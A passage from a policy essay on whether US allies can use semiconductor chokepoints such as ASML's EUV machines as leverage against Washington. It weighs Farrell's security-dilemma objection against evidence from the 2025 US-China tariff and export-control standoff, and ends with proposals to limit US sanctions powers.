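Private firms make chips, whereas governments ran the bomb programmes. Private ownership gives Washington more ways to apply pressure, though it is not entirely new, since a Belgian company owned the Congo mine. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, argue that a great power can gain by pressing firms directly when an action costs the firm less than it is worth to the great power. Pressing their government instead gives up some of that advantage but can influence firms that the great power cannot reach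 directly.

In the chip cases, Washington has worked through both companies and allied governments. TSMC dropped Huawei as a customer in 2020 at little lasting cost, while in 2019 Washington went to Dutch Prime Minister Rutte to stop ASML's sale of an EUV machine to China. An allied government that wants to use its chip industry as leverage therefore has to worry that its companies will reach their own terms with Washington first.

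The largest difference is probably the American technology in allies' semiconductor products. Congo's uranium contained none, and Washington had to find other mines to reduce its dependence. In 1975 it needed French and Canadian cooperation to deny South Korea the nuclear technology Seoul wanted to buy. The United States itself supplies many of the chip industry's inputs, from design software to ASML's light sources. If an ally cut off supplies, Washington could harm the ally by withholding them without any other country's help, though this would prolong its own shortage.

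Pham and Scholten see this interdependence as a deterrent to China. Among allies, it means that any one of several governments can stop production, but none can restart it alone. This gives each of them a veto, which is much more useful for blocking an action than for winning concessions.

### Farrell's objection

Farrell objects to the whole approach in an October 2026 essay introducing a *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote with Abraham Newman and Yeling Tan. The three argue that policymakers focus on what leverage they and others have, and neglect what happens when many countries build it up at once. The result is a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind, leaving everyone less safe.

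An ally could easily set off a cycle of mistrust with Washington. If the Dutch government made plans to withhold EUV machines purely as a defence against another American cut-off, Washington could not be sure the plans were defensive. It might pay for a rival technology or tighten its control over ASML's American suppliers. The Dutch would then have a stronger reason to remove American parts, which would look to Washington like preparation for a dispute.

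China has already used its chokepoints to punish Japan for a statement about security. According to EUISS (2026), the EU's security research institute, China halted all exports of certain critical raw materials to Japan in early 2026, after Prime Minister Takaichi said that Japanese forces might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Clayton and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to Farrell's by different reasoning. In their model, each country that withdraws from a shared system to protect itself makes the system less useful to the rest, who then have more reason to leave. As a result, countries give up too much trade for the security they gain.

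The best reply is that states able to hurt each other can also have reason to stop escalating. *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026) compares the United States and China to nuclear powers under mutually assured destruction. In the spring of 2025, American tariffs on Chinese goods rose to as much as 145%, and China answered with its own tariffs and with export licences for seven rare earths. Washington cut the tariffs in May and later eased some of its controls on chips and chip software. That autumn, the United States extended its Entity List rules, and China replied ten days later with its broadest export controls so far. Within weeks, both suspended their new measures but did not repeal them.

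Natalucci and Rebucci, writing after these events, use them to test the idea that only the United States has the power to coerce. If that were true, China should have given way or retaliated only symbolically, but it did neither. They describe the result as "unstable stability", in which crises recur but end in de-escalation.

This is good evidence that chokepoints don't always lead to escalation, but weaker evidence that the calm will last, because both countries are trying to end their dependence. The Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade* warns that the truce will erode if one of them succeeds first, which is a slower form of the security dilemma Farrell describes.

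Allies would also find it hard to copy China. Fishman points out that China earned only about $3.4 billion from exports of rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024. US Geological Survey researchers estimate that losing 30% of the American supply of neodymium, one of those elements, would reduce US GDP by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, China could do far more harm than it would suffer. China also does not depend on American troops. The Netherlands relies on American protection and has a much smaller economy, in which ASML alone had revenue of €32.7 billion in 2025.

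The reply therefore supports a narrow use of allied chokepoints. An ally might keep one in reserve to discourage Washington from cutting off something vital, since both sides would lose if either acted. Even this requires the ally to be willing to act. Sandbu (2026) observes in *It is time for Europe to weaponise its chokepoints* that having instruments of coercion is different from being willing to use them, and he thinks Europe's leaders are not yet willing.

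The United States could also reduce the problem by limiting itself. Clayton and colleagues find that a great power can gain from credibly restricting its own coercion, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives and the great power keeps the network that makes it powerful. Fishman doubts that promises of restraint would be enough, since every American president this century has imposed sanctions at roughly twice the rate of his predecessor. He wants laws that limit the president's power to sanction treaty allies. Congress would have to pass those laws, and it is currently considering the MATCH Act.
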